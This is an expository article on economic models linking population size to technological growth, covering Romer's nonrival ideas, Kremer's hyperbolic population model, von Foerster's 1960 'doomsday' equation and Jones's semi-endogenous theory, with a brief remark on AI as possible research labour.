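# Population size and long-run technological growth: semi-endogenous models, their historical tests, and AI researchers

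## How the number of people can affect the growth of technology

Several economic models tie the growth of technology to the size of the human population. In these models, technology means a stock of useful instructions, such as designs, recipes, formulas and scientific laws. A larger population can come up with more instructions, and everyone can use each one. Economists developed the models to explain why living standards barely rose for most of history and then began to rise steadily. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. The models differ on how strongly population affects technological growth, and some economists doubt that it determines the pace at all. Economists' equations have also entered debates about artificial intelligence, because software that does research might take the place of people in the models.

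### Formulas and doses

Only one person can use a dose of vaccine, so protecting a million people takes a million doses. But the vaccine's formula only has to be discovered once, and any number of factories can then follow it at the same time without using it up. Economists call the dose rival and the formula nonrival. In the lecture *The past and future of economic growth*, Jones (2021) calls nonrival things "infinitely usable" and gives the design of the COVID-19 vaccines, calculus and computer code as examples.

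In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1989) distinguishes nonrivalry from excludability, which is an owner's power to stop others from using a thing. A patent makes a vaccine formula partly excludable, but the formula is still nonrival because using it leaves no less of it for others. Romer also distinguishes designs, which are nonrival, from skills, which are rival. The ability to add is rival because it is tied to a person, who can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

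Nonrivalry changes how output grows with the size of an economy. Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive and then builds one factory with 100 workers. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the firm's output without any new design work. If the firm had also spent 20,000 hours on design instead of 10,000, and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original storage capacity. Doubling every input, including design work, would then more than double output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

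It also follows that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas and not on ideas per person. Making a million office workers more productive with computers takes a million computers. A spreadsheet program, once somebody has written it, serves all million of them. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the article he was drafting when he gave the lecture, reduces the point to one line. Let A be the level of technology, and let a share s of the people do research while the rest make goods. In the simplest case each goods worker's output is proportional to A, and income per person y is

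y = A × (1 − s)

The number of people does not appear. If the population doubles, each person can still use all of A, whereas a fixed stock of machines or land would have to be shared among twice as many people.

Ideas also cross borders, so the population that matters is usually the world's. Jones assumes that Luxembourg and Singapore grow partly on the ideas of researchers in other countries. Kremer makes the same argument about Belgium in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), attributing its wealth to the skills and institutions that let it use other countries' inventions. Comparing large and small modern countries therefore provides little evidence about whether population drives technology.

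### The idea production function

The other half of the theory is an equation for where new ideas come from, the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

The left side of the equation is the amount by which technology rises in a year. On the right side, L is research labour, the number of people looking for new ideas. If a fixed share of the population does research, L rises in proportion to the population. The constant δ sets how productive research is in general. Nobody can count ideas in comparable units, so economists usually measure A by total factor productivity (TFP), the output beyond what measured capital and labour account for.

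The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, is the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises when 1 percent more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow by only 41 percent, and doubling the flow takes four times as many researchers.

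The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the search for more. Past discoveries can help. Romer compares an engineer working today with one of equal education a century ago, and the modern one is more productive because of the knowledge that others have since accumulated. Past discoveries can also hinder, if the easy finds came first and only hard ones remain. φ gives the net result. Dividing both sides of the equation by A turns the yearly amount into a proportional growth rate:

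(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^−β, where β = 1 − φ

So β is the rate at which proportional progress gets harder as technology advances. The table shows what happens when technology has doubled but the number of researchers has stayed the same.

| φ | β | New technology per year | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | doubles | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | rises by 41% | falls by 29% |
| 0 | 1 | unchanged | halves |
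| −1 | 2 | halves | falls by 75% |

When φ = 1, old knowledge helps just enough for a constant number of researchers to keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. When φ is between 0 and 1, old knowledge still helps, and the same number of researchers add more each year than they did the year before, but the additions shrink relative to what already exists. When φ is below 0, even the absolute additions shrink. These last two cases are easy to confuse because the percentage growth rate falls in both.

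Models with φ = 1 are fully endogenous, meaning that constant research effort sustains a constant growth rate. Romer's original equation is one of these, with λ = 1 as well, and he wrote that he chose the linear form for "analytical convenience". Semi-endogenous models have φ below 1, so growth can last only if research effort keeps growing, which ultimately requires population growth.

A scale effect is any effect of population size on technology, and the choice of φ also determines which kind a model has. Suppose λ = 1 and the number of researchers doubles permanently. If φ = 1, the growth rate also doubles permanently, which is a strong scale effect. If φ is below 1, technology grows faster for a while, but further progress gets harder as A rises, and the growth rate falls back to what it would have been without the doubling. The level of technology stays higher, which is a weak scale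 effect. It ends up 2^(λ/β) times what it would otherwise have been, or about 41 percent higher when β = 2.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Arguments about long-run growth often involve three kinds of curve, which are easiest to tell apart by their doubling times. In each column below, a quantity starts at 1 and takes 100 years to reach 2.

| Doubling | Linear (years) | Exponential (years) | Hyperbolic (years) |
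|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 to 4 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 to 8 | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| 8 to 16 | 800 | 100 | 12.5 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so every doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth adds the same percentage each year. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as a power of the level. In the table, the rate is proportional to the level, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings in the hyperbolic column would take only 200 years in total, and the formula therefore reaches infinity at a finite date. No real population or economy can do that, so a hyperbola can describe only a limited period of history, after which something must interrupt the growth.

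With a constant number of researchers, the idea production function gives linear growth in technology when φ = 0, exponential growth when φ = 1 and hyperbolic growth when φ = 2. Semi-endogenous models exclude values as high as 2. But technology can also grow hyperbolically at a lower φ if better technology increases the population and a larger population produces more technology.

World population growth does seem to have accelerated. In the estimates that Kremer assembled, population doubled three times in the 700,000 years between 1,000,000 BC and 300,000 BC, from 125,000 to 1 million. Between 1920 and 1970, it doubled in 50 years. The acceleration was not smooth. Population took about 500 years to grow from 50 million to 100 million, and the next doubling, which began in 500 BC, took about 1,100 years. Kremer acknowledges measurement error in the figures but sees little doubt that growth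 sped up over human history.

### The Malthusian link

Population could follow technology through the mechanism that Thomas Malthus described in 1798. Land is limited, so with a given level of technology, more people means less output per person. When income rises above the level at which births and deaths balance, population grows until income has fallen back. Under this Malthusian link, better technology eventually leads to a larger population but not to higher income per person. In Kremer's simple version, output is A × N^α on a fixed amount of land, where A is technology, N is population and 1 − α is the share of output that goes to land. Income per person is then A / N^(1−α). If land's share is one-third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a doubling of technology lets population grow eightfold before income returns to its old level. Kremer's model combines this link with the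 idea production function, so more people produce more ideas, and the resulting technology supports more people.

The loop no longer works this way. Birth rates fell as incomes rose (the demographic transition), and better technology now makes people richer without making them more numerous. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2 percent a year, according to Kremer's figures. In some places the link between income and births had weakened earlier. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany from 1730 to 1870, finds that the long-run relation between wages and birth rates disappeared in the early nineteenth century. German population growth then doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8 percent a year, but there was no lasting fall in real wages. The study attributes this stability in wages to technological progress that kept pace with population growth.

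### Where the theory came from

The idea that people create technology as well as putting pressure on land predates the equations. Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, argued that a higher population means more potential inventors, and Julian Simon made the same case in books of 1977 and 1981. According to Kremer, Kuznets also pointed to the concentration of innovation in cities, where people exchange ideas more intensively and can specialise more. If he was right, each inventor becomes more productive as the population grows, and λ could be above 1.

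Boserup (1965), in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. She studied traditional farming and argued that improvements come from within agricultural communities, because people have to adopt more productive methods when their population outgrows what their current ones can feed. Her explanation relies on the need for food, whereas Kuznets and Simon expect some of the extra people to have ideas. Kremer finds her account hard to reconcile with history. If need drives invention, rising incomes should have weakened the effort to invent, yet incomes and the pace of technological change rose together over most of history.

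The idea of nonrivalry came from a separate line of work, on markets for knowledge. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, observed that the use of information about production "need not depend on the rate of production". A firm needs to learn a method only once, whether it makes ten units with it or ten million. Arrow was mainly concerned with the problem this creates for markets. Since passing on information costs so little, society does best if everyone gets it free, but then nobody profits from producing it. A generation later, Romer addressed this problem with a full model of growth in which firms pay for research and recover the cost by selling the resulting goods for more than they cost to make.

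The review *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* credits Ronald Lee with the first dynamic model to contain both the Malthusian feedback, in which people crowd the land, and the Boserupian feedback, in which they advance technology. Extra people crowd the land at once, but the ideas they add take time to accumulate, so faster population growth can lower incomes for a long while even if it eventually raises them.

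### Where the views divide

Economists who accept the idea production function still disagree about whether technological growth depends on the size of the population or on its growth rate. If φ is 1, a large, constant population can sustain rapid technological growth indefinitely. If φ is below 1, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero when the population is constant, and in Jones's steady state it is proportional to the population growth rate. Because birth rates are falling, the two cases lead to very different forecasts.

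Other economists question whether growth models should include population size. In Romer's own model the growth rate depends on human capital, meaning education and training, and he concluded that a large population "is not sufficient to generate growth". A populous country with too little human capital might not grow at all. Kuruc, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, states the usual view that an economy with more people and resources will discover more ideas if other things are equal. Often they are not, because a larger population may have less schooling or land per person, and societies may differ far more in the institutions that turn ideas into output than in population size.

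L may not have to stand for human beings. Jones suggests that artificial intelligence could assist researchers or even replace them, and if it replaced them, growth could speed up without faster population growth. Romer's distinction between skills and designs suggests why machines might matter so much. A scientist's skills belong to one person, and the next scientist has to train for just as many years. A program that can do research is itself a design, so it can be copied at almost no cost, though every running copy needs computing power, which is rival. It is disputed how many human researchers such a copy is worth, and whether any number of copies could make up for the parts of research that still need people, laboratories or time.

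## The view that a larger population makes technology advance faster

In his 1993 case for this view, the economist Michael Kremer assumed that technology limits how many people the land can feed, and that each person is as likely to invent something in a large population as in a small one. If both assumptions hold, the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population. Growth theorists of the time knew that their models tied technological change to population size, but they usually dismissed this implication as contrary to the evidence. Kremer argued that it fits most of human history.

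### From land and labour to a hyperbola

With a fixed amount of land, income per person is

y = A / N^(1−α)

where N is population, α is labour's exponent in production and 1 − α is land's share of output. Let ȳ be the income at which births and deaths balance. If population adjusts at once, income never leaves ȳ, and each level of technology supports exactly one size of population:

N = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

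A 1 percent improvement in technology then raises population by 1/(1−α) percent.

For technology, Kremer begins with the simplest idea production function. Everybody is a potential inventor, so L = N, and λ and φ are both 1. Technology therefore grows at the rate δN. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast, so

(dN/dt)/N = kN, where k = δ/(1−α)

If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, N would not appear on the right-hand side, and population would grow exponentially. In this model, the population growth rate rises as population grows, whereas in biologists' models of animals with a limited food supply, it falls.

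To find the path of population over time, rewrite the equation as dN/N² = k dt and integrate from a starting population N₀:

1/N(t) = 1/N₀ − kt, or N(t) = N₀ / (1 − kN₀t)

The reciprocal of population falls along a straight line. It reaches zero at t = 1/(kN₀), and at that date population is infinite.

Kremer fitted a line to estimates of world population over the past million years and found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year. The line gives annual growth of 0.52 percent at 1 billion people and 1.57 percent at 3 billion. In his data, growth was above the line from 1800 to 1850 (0.58 percent a year, starting at 900 million people) and below it from 1850 to 1875 (0.40 percent a year, starting at 1.2 billion). In the 1960s, when the population was just over 3 billion, it grew by 2.0 percent a year, well above the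 line.

The same number determines when the formula diverges. World population in 1960 was 3.019 billion, so the formula reaches infinity after 1 / (0.00524 × 3.019), or about 63 years, in 2023. Its results stayed close to the actual population for the first half of that time, giving 5.7 billion people for 1990 when there were 5.3 billion. For 2000 it gives 8.2 billion, which the world did not reach until about 2025, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations figures.

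The model appeals partly because it needs no special event to start growth. In many rival theories, an economy jumps suddenly from stagnation to steady growth. Kremer objects that these theories rarely predict when the jump will come, and that they treat most of history as stagnation even though it produced the wheel, the plough, the compass and Euclid's geometry. In his model, progress was always under way but was slow when there were few people to make it. A line through the origin is enough to describe both the Stone Age and the nineteenth century.

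### The general version

The simple model implies that the growth rate of technology should have risen steeply after 1945, because population did. Jones pointed out that productivity growth was flat or falling in those decades, and proposed letting φ be below 1. Kremer accepts that this is possible and puts the general idea production function into his model. Technology then grows at the rate δ N^λ A^−(1−φ). Under the Malthusian link, A is proportional to N^(1−α), and substituting this for A makes the growth rate of population proportional to

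N^(λ − (1−α)(1−φ))

The first term in the exponent is the contribution of extra inventors. The second lowers the exponent when φ is below 1, because a larger population needs better technology to feed it, and better technology then makes further proportional progress harder. The reduction is small because technology has to rise only a little to feed many more people. Suppose λ = 1 and φ = 0, so that each invention adds a constant absolute amount to technology. If α is two-thirds, the growth rate of population rises as N^(2/3). If the model also includes capital and land's share is only one-tenth, the growth rate rises as N^0.9, which would be hard to distinguish from simple proportionality in data this rough.

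Population history alone therefore cannot separate λ from φ, because many pairs of values give the same exponent. On a suggestion from the economist Robert Lucas, Kremer adds a second equation from the modern period. In Jones's steady state, technology grows at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of population. Kremer takes productivity growth to be 2 percent a year and population growth in the leading economies to be 1 percent, which gives

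λ = 2(1−φ)

The long historical record, in which growth was roughly proportional to population, requires the exponent to be about 1. With α = 2/3 this means

λ − (1−φ)/3 = 1

Putting the first equation into the second leaves (5/3)(1−φ) = 1, so φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5.

For λ to be above 1, the gains from contact and specialisation that Kuznets saw in cities would have to outweigh any duplication of work. The values of φ and λ also depend heavily on the modern growth rates. If productivity had grown by 1 percent a year instead of 2, the same two equations would give φ = −1/2 and λ = 3/2.

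When φ is 2/5, the model is semi-endogenous, but population and technology still grow hyperbolically as long as the Malthusian link holds. Explaining the history Kremer studied therefore does not require a strong scale effect.

### Why φ is unlikely to exceed 1

A sceptic could produce the same curve without giving people any role in advancing technology. If λ is 0, technology advances regardless of population, and φ can be chosen to make population growth proportional to population. With α at two-thirds, φ must be 4. Technology would then accelerate because each discovery made the next ones much easier, and population would grow only in response.

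Kremer rejects this alternative with modern data. If φ were 4, technology's growth rate would be proportional to A³, so a doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise nearly that much.

The argument extends to any φ above 1. Even with a constant population, the growth rate g of technology would then increase by (φ−1)g² each year, so it would rise faster as it got higher. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year over the nineteenth century. It should then have risen by even more in the twentieth, to above 3.5 percent, but it did not. If φ is at most 1, the drag term cannot be negative, so λ must be about 1 or more for the historical exponent to equal 1.

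This reasoning assumes that φ was the same in prehistory as it is now. Kremer admits that he cannot use time series to rule out a φ that was about 4 until recently and then fell below 1. He finds this implausible because it would mean that each discovery now does less to help produce the next than it did when inventors were tinkerers without systematic science. His objection rests on a judgement about the nature of research, not on the population figures.

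### How incomes rise and births fall

The simple model wrongly implies that income per person never changes, because it assumes that population adjusts instantly. Real populations take time to grow, and Kremer shows that this delay is enough to produce rising incomes.

Suppose that population growth is negative when people are destitute, zero at income ȳ, and rises with income above ȳ. For income to stay constant, population has to grow fast enough to offset each year's technological improvement, which in the simple version means at the rate kN. It will grow that fast only if income is somewhat above ȳ. A few generations later, N is larger and technology is improving faster, so population has to grow faster to hold income constant, and that requires a higher income. Income therefore rises slowly over time. In the distant past, the required growth rate was a tiny fraction of a percent, so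 income would have been almost indistinguishable from ȳ.

Population growth also has a maximum rate. Once technology improves too fast for population to keep up, even at that rate, income per person rises. For example, if the maximum is 2 percent a year, a k of 0.52 puts the turning point at about 3.8 billion people, slightly more than were alive in 1970. The 2 percent figure comes from the historical record, so the match with history is not an independent test.

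The last step is the demographic transition. Kremer assumes that above some level of income, births fall as people get richer. He cites several possible reasons, including that higher wages make parents' time more expensive, that families invest in education, and that women's earning power rises relative to men's. In the model, income must eventually reach that level, after which population growth slows and income grows faster. The model explains why a society would reach the transition, but Kremer relies on other research for how parents behave during it.

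### Populous poor countries and small rich ones

China and India had enormous populations for centuries but, in modern times, produced little new technology for their size. Kremer answers that poverty may make people less inventive. Suppose each person's research productivity varies as y^ε, where y is income per person and ε measures how strongly productivity depends on income. With land and technology fixed, a larger population lowers income per person, so there are more potential inventors but each invents less. Total research falls only if ε is greater than 1/(1−α), where 1−α is land's share of income. If that share is one-third, the threshold is 3.

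In the model without capital, doubling the population lowers income per person by 21 percent. Total research still rises by 26 percent if research productivity varies with the square of income, but falls by 21 percent if it varies with the fourth power. Once capital is added, total research falls only if productivity depends more strongly on income. With labour's share at 0.6, capital's at 0.3 and land's at 0.1, research productivity would have to increase faster than the seventh power of income for total research to fall.

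The reply makes the prediction ambiguous for comparisons between countries. Where customs or policies favour large families, income settles at a lower level, so such a country could have more people but less invention. The prediction is firmer for changes over time. In the Malthusian period, population grew because technology had improved, so the extra people did not make anyone poorer than before. Each person's inventiveness stayed the same while the number of people rose. Kremer concedes that institutions may matter more than population over a few decades or between countries, and he relies on very long periods to average out such differences.

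Small rich countries pose the opposite problem, and Kremer's answer is that Belgium uses other countries' inventions. The equation still applies to the world as a whole, even if technology spreads after a long delay. Excluding modern countries leaves two possible tests, and Kremer uses both: the history of the whole world, which happened only once, and the few societies that geography cut off from one another for thousands of years.

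He does not conclude that governments should encourage births. A single country can use technology from abroad and let its citizens choose how many children to have. His model also leaves out exhaustible resources and any upper limit to technology, either of which could make a larger population poorer in the long run.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois had fitted almost the same curve 33 years earlier, without an economic model. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with animals, which compete for food and so multiply more slowly as they become more crowded. Human beings can communicate and form coalitions, and the engineers reasoned that a larger coalition might be better at overcoming natural hazards. They therefore let the growth rate rise as a power of population. Using 24 estimates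 of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, they obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The typical error was about 7 percent. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is nearly identical to Kremer's, and at 1 billion people it too gives growth of 0.52 percent a year.

The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026. To show how stable the trend had been, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their margin of error was five and a half years either way, too wide to identify a particular day. They chose Friday, November 13, which was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026) that the choice was a joke.

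The paper made headlines around the world. It argued that technology had always kept up with the need for food and would continue to, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in von Foerster's archive that the paper was originally going to say humanity would "choke". It also proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the average family to just over two children.

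It is uncertain how seriously they meant all this. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, but he defended the article earnestly in *Science*. He never wrote about demography again, and MacEachern does not think the archive settles the question. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and calls it tongue-in-cheek, with the serious purpose of urging people to limit population growth before finite resources did.

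Demographers objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The public health expert Harold Dorn expected the forecast to set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to a news report in *Science* quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The forecast took longer to fail than he expected. The table compares the formula with Kremer's population figures for 1960 to 1980 and with the UN-based projection for 2026. Growth rates in the first three rows are yearly averages over the following decade.

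| Date | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.33 | infinite | 0.83% |

For three decades, world population was larger than the formula predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, observed that it was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. The departure from the formula was visible earlier in the growth rate, which peaked in 1963, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. By the 1980s the growth rate was clearly below the formula's, but population was already far enough above the prediction to stay there for another decade.

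The 2026 figure in the table is the July total from Statistics Times plus four and a half months of growth. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower July total, 8.2 billion. With either total, the predicted growth rates are far too high. The 1960 formula passed 8.33 billion in 2004, when it predicted growth of 4.5 percent a year, and Kremer's line predicts 4.4 percent for a population of that size. The actual rate is less than a fifth of either prediction.

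Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Kremer's full model does, but he published it three decades after population growth had peaked, so it accounts for a slowdown he already knew about. The doomsday prediction failed because the Malthusian link broke, meaning that better technology stopped producing more people. Neither that failure nor population figures since the break can show whether more people still produce better technology, so the evidence has to come from productivity and from research itself.

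The UN (2024) expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline. At the values of φ and λ that Kremer derived, the growth rate of technology would eventually fall along with population growth.

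## The view that lasting growth needs a growing number of researchers

In 1950, fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers worked in research and development in the United States. By the late 1980s almost one million did, yet productivity was not growing any faster. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, used this contrast to reject the models in which φ = 1. In his own semi-endogenous theory, growth lasts only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

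### More scientists without faster growth

If φ and λ are both 1, a fivefold rise in researchers should have turned productivity growth of 1 percent a year into 5 percent. Jones instead found no clear trend in productivity growth in the United States or Germany, and a decline in France and Japan. The number of researchers in Japan had more than tripled, from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987.

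Growth did not accelerate over the longer run either. Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast would be too high by only about 5 percent. Yet education, openness to trade and investment in equipment had all increased in many rich countries since the Second World War, and in various endogenous growth models, each of these increases would permanently raise the growth rate.

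The averages behind this comparison are imprecise. When Jones compared US growth in 1880–1929 with growth in 1950–1987, the 95 percent confidence interval allowed for an increase of up to 1.88 percentage points, which would have roughly doubled the growth rate. But a fivefold increase in researchers should have multiplied it by five.

A defender of φ = 1 could reply that research in one country raises productivity in others, so national figures miss the effect. Jones answered that pooling the four countries does not change the result, because the number of researchers rose in all of them. Some other force might have cancelled the effect of the extra researchers, but it would have had to worsen exponentially for decades. Jones called this kind of defence "intellectually unpleasant". Other economists proposed a less arbitrary one, in which the extra researchers spread out over a growing range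 of products.

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, then modified Romer's model to fit the evidence, mainly by lowering φ.

### The steady-state growth rate

Let g be the growth rate of technology:

g = δ L^λ A^−β

For g to stay constant, L^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, then L^λ grows at λn. If technology grows at g, then A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

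g = λn / β

The long-run growth rate of technology depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. For the US economy as a whole, Jones puts β at about 3 if λ is 1. With β = 3.1 and the number of researchers growing by 1 percent a year, technology grows by 0.32 percent a year and takes about 215 years to double. To sustain technology growth of 2 percent a year, the number of researchers would have to grow by 6.2 percent a year, doubling about every 11 years.

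The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a time, because a larger share of people can go into research. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, so in the long run the growth rate of the number of researchers, n, can be no higher than the growth rate of the population.

### What a one-off doubling of researchers does

Away from the steady state, the growth rate changes over time. Its own proportional rate of change is

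(dg/dt)/g = λn − βg

If g is above λn/β, the right-hand side is negative and growth slows. If g is below λn/β, growth speeds up.

Suppose technology is growing at a steady 1 percent a year and a government doubles the number of researchers, which then keeps growing at the same rate as before. With λ = 1, technology growth jumps to 2 percent and then gradually falls back towards 1 percent. The middle column of the table gives Jones's calculations of how long growth takes to fall halfway back. The last column gives the value of 2^(λ/β).

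| β | Years until growth falls to 1.5% | Long-run level of technology, compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 | 32 times as high |
| 1 | 41 | twice as high |
| 3 | 14 | 26% higher |
| 5 | 8 | 15% higher |

The steady growth rate is 1 percent in every row, so the number of researchers must be growing faster in the rows with a higher β. At β = 3, the doubling eventually puts technology 23 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and the lead grows no further. At β = 0.2, the boost fades so slowly that it would be hard to distinguish from a permanent rise in growth, even with a century of data. A permanent research subsidy also raises growth only temporarily.

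The return to steady growth need not be smooth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) adds research spending and the gradual obsolescence of knowledge to a model of this type. Population growth still drives long-run growth. But if existing knowledge hinders new discoveries strongly enough, an economy whose knowledge is above trend finds too few new ideas to replace those that become obsolete. Knowledge then falls below trend, discovery becomes easier, and knowledge rises above trend again. Le Van and colleagues present the parameter values behind their most complex cycles as a theoretical stress test and did not estimate them from data.

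### Whether better researchers could replace more researchers

Jones argues that education can raise effective research effort but cannot keep raising it, so it does not remove the need for population growth. Suppose each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive. Twenty years of schooling then makes researchers more than twice as productive as people without any. The next generation also starts with no schooling and reaches the same level after twenty years, so researchers' productivity does not keep growing from one generation to the next.

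For skills to grow exponentially, each generation would have to learn faster in proportion to what its parents knew. A child whose parents had twice the skills would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school. Jones sees essentially no evidence for this.

A similar objection applies to Jones's own theory. In the slides *How I Work and Other Random Points* (2023), he points out that every theory of lasting exponential growth assumes that some quantity grows in proportion to its own size. Romer chose ideas, Robert Lucas chose human capital, and Jones chose population. He defends his choice on the biological ground that cells, bacteria and people all reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Some bacteria double every 20 minutes, and with unlimited food a colony would equal the mass of the Earth within two days. This explains why a population can grow exponentially, but it gives no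 reason to expect births to keep exceeding deaths.

### Where American growth came from

With population growing by 1 percent a year, the steady-state formula gives growth of about 0.3 percent a year, but US income per person has grown by about 2 percent. Jones argues that the gap exists because the United States has been far from its steady state since 1950. In his account, several changes have raised the level of income, one after another or together, and their combined effect has looked like steady growth. The table gives his rough accounting.

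| Source of growth in US income per person since the 1950s | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Less misallocation of people and resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, or slightly under a year per decade. Each extra year of schooling raises a worker's output by roughly 5 to 7 percent, so the increase added about half a percentage point to annual growth in output per worker. The share of the population in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent as women entered the labour force.

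Misallocation means that people or resources are not where they would produce most. Jones gives the example of Sandra Day O'Connor, the future Supreme Court justice, who finished third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952 but whose only private-sector job offer was as a legal secretary. White men made up 94 percent of US doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. The figure of 0.3 points comes from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans. Jones regards it as very uncertain, partly because other economists found that allocation within US manufacturing had got worse, although measurement error may explain most of that finding.

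New ideas account for the remaining 1 percentage point. Jones assumes that λ/β is one-third, so a labour force growing by 1 percent a year contributes 0.33 points. He attributes the other 0.67 to a rising share of workers in research, which would have had to grow by 2 percent a year. This rate is a residual, but a direct count gives a fairly similar one. According to Jones (2002), the share of US workers in research tripled between 1950 and 1993, to just over three-quarters of a percent, which is growth of about 2.6 percent a year. Official counts leave out much of what might be called research, such as the work of starting a new kind of business.

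On these numbers, population growth accounted for about a sixth of US growth, which Jones rounds to "around 20 percent". The share depends heavily on the assumed ratio of one-third. Jones cites a study of the resettlement of East Germans in West Germany after the Second World War that estimated the equivalent ratio at 0.89. At that value, population growth would have contributed 0.89 points, or nearly half of all growth. Jones suggests that regional studies may give higher numbers because they count activity that merely moved from one place to another.

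### Why growth might slow

Every source of growth in the table except population growth must eventually run out. People cannot spend more than their whole lives in school, and the schooling of successive generations of Americans has already levelled off. The shares of people in work and in research cannot exceed 100 percent, and allocation cannot improve once it is perfect. Only population growth would then remain, and income per person would grow by about 0.33 percent a year. At that rate it would take about 210 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2 percent.

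The accounting gives no date for this slowdown. Jones thinks that the temporary trends could last another 50 or even 100 years. He does see an early sign in research employment, which grew more slowly after 2003 than before:

| Growth in research employment per year | Before 2003 | 2003–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (from 1981) | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| OECD countries (from 1981) | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| OECD, China and Russia (from 1991) | 3.2% | 3.0% |

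If the US slowdown were permanent and research elsewhere did not matter, long-run growth would fall by the same 38 percent. Adding China removes most of the decline. How much China should count depends on how much of its research produces discoveries new to the world rather than helping it catch up, and Jones leaves that open.

### The missing Einsteins

The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or between one and two for every thousand people. Many people who could have made important discoveries never had the chance, and Jones calls finding them the search for "new Einsteins". The United States, western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people. China and India each have at least that many, but few people in either country had the education or opportunity to do research in the past.

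If λ/β is one-third and economic development tripled the number of researchers, incomes would eventually be 44 percent higher. If it multiplied the number by seven, they would be 91 percent higher. Jones estimates that if half of this gain came within a century, it could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

Rich countries have also missed talent at home. Women were less than 3 percent of US inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 percent in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers behind this gap could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to US growth over the next century. Another study found that girls, children of some races and children from poor neighbourhoods have less contact with inventors while growing up, even when their mathematics scores are as good as other children's. It also found that such contact strongly affects who becomes an inventor.

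All of these gains are level effects, so they can delay the slowdown but not prevent it, though the delay could be long. If the share of the world's people who do research rose by 2 percent a year from its present level, it would take about 115 years to increase tenfold, and even then only 1 or 2 percent of people would be researchers.

### Institutions over the very long run

Jones has also applied the theory to the period before modern growth. His 2001 article *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* starts from a loop like Kremer's between people and ideas.

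The model adds a choice about fertility. The demographic transition, which Kremer assumed, therefore follows from how parents respond to rising wages.

The other addition is property rights, which Jones represents by the share of output that goes to inventors. A higher share draws more people into research by making it more rewarding. In his simulations, the feedback between people and ideas was central to the escape from stagnation, but the rise in inventors' share of output was arguably the most important factor. Population growth increased the number of potential inventors, and better institutions led a larger fraction of them to invent.

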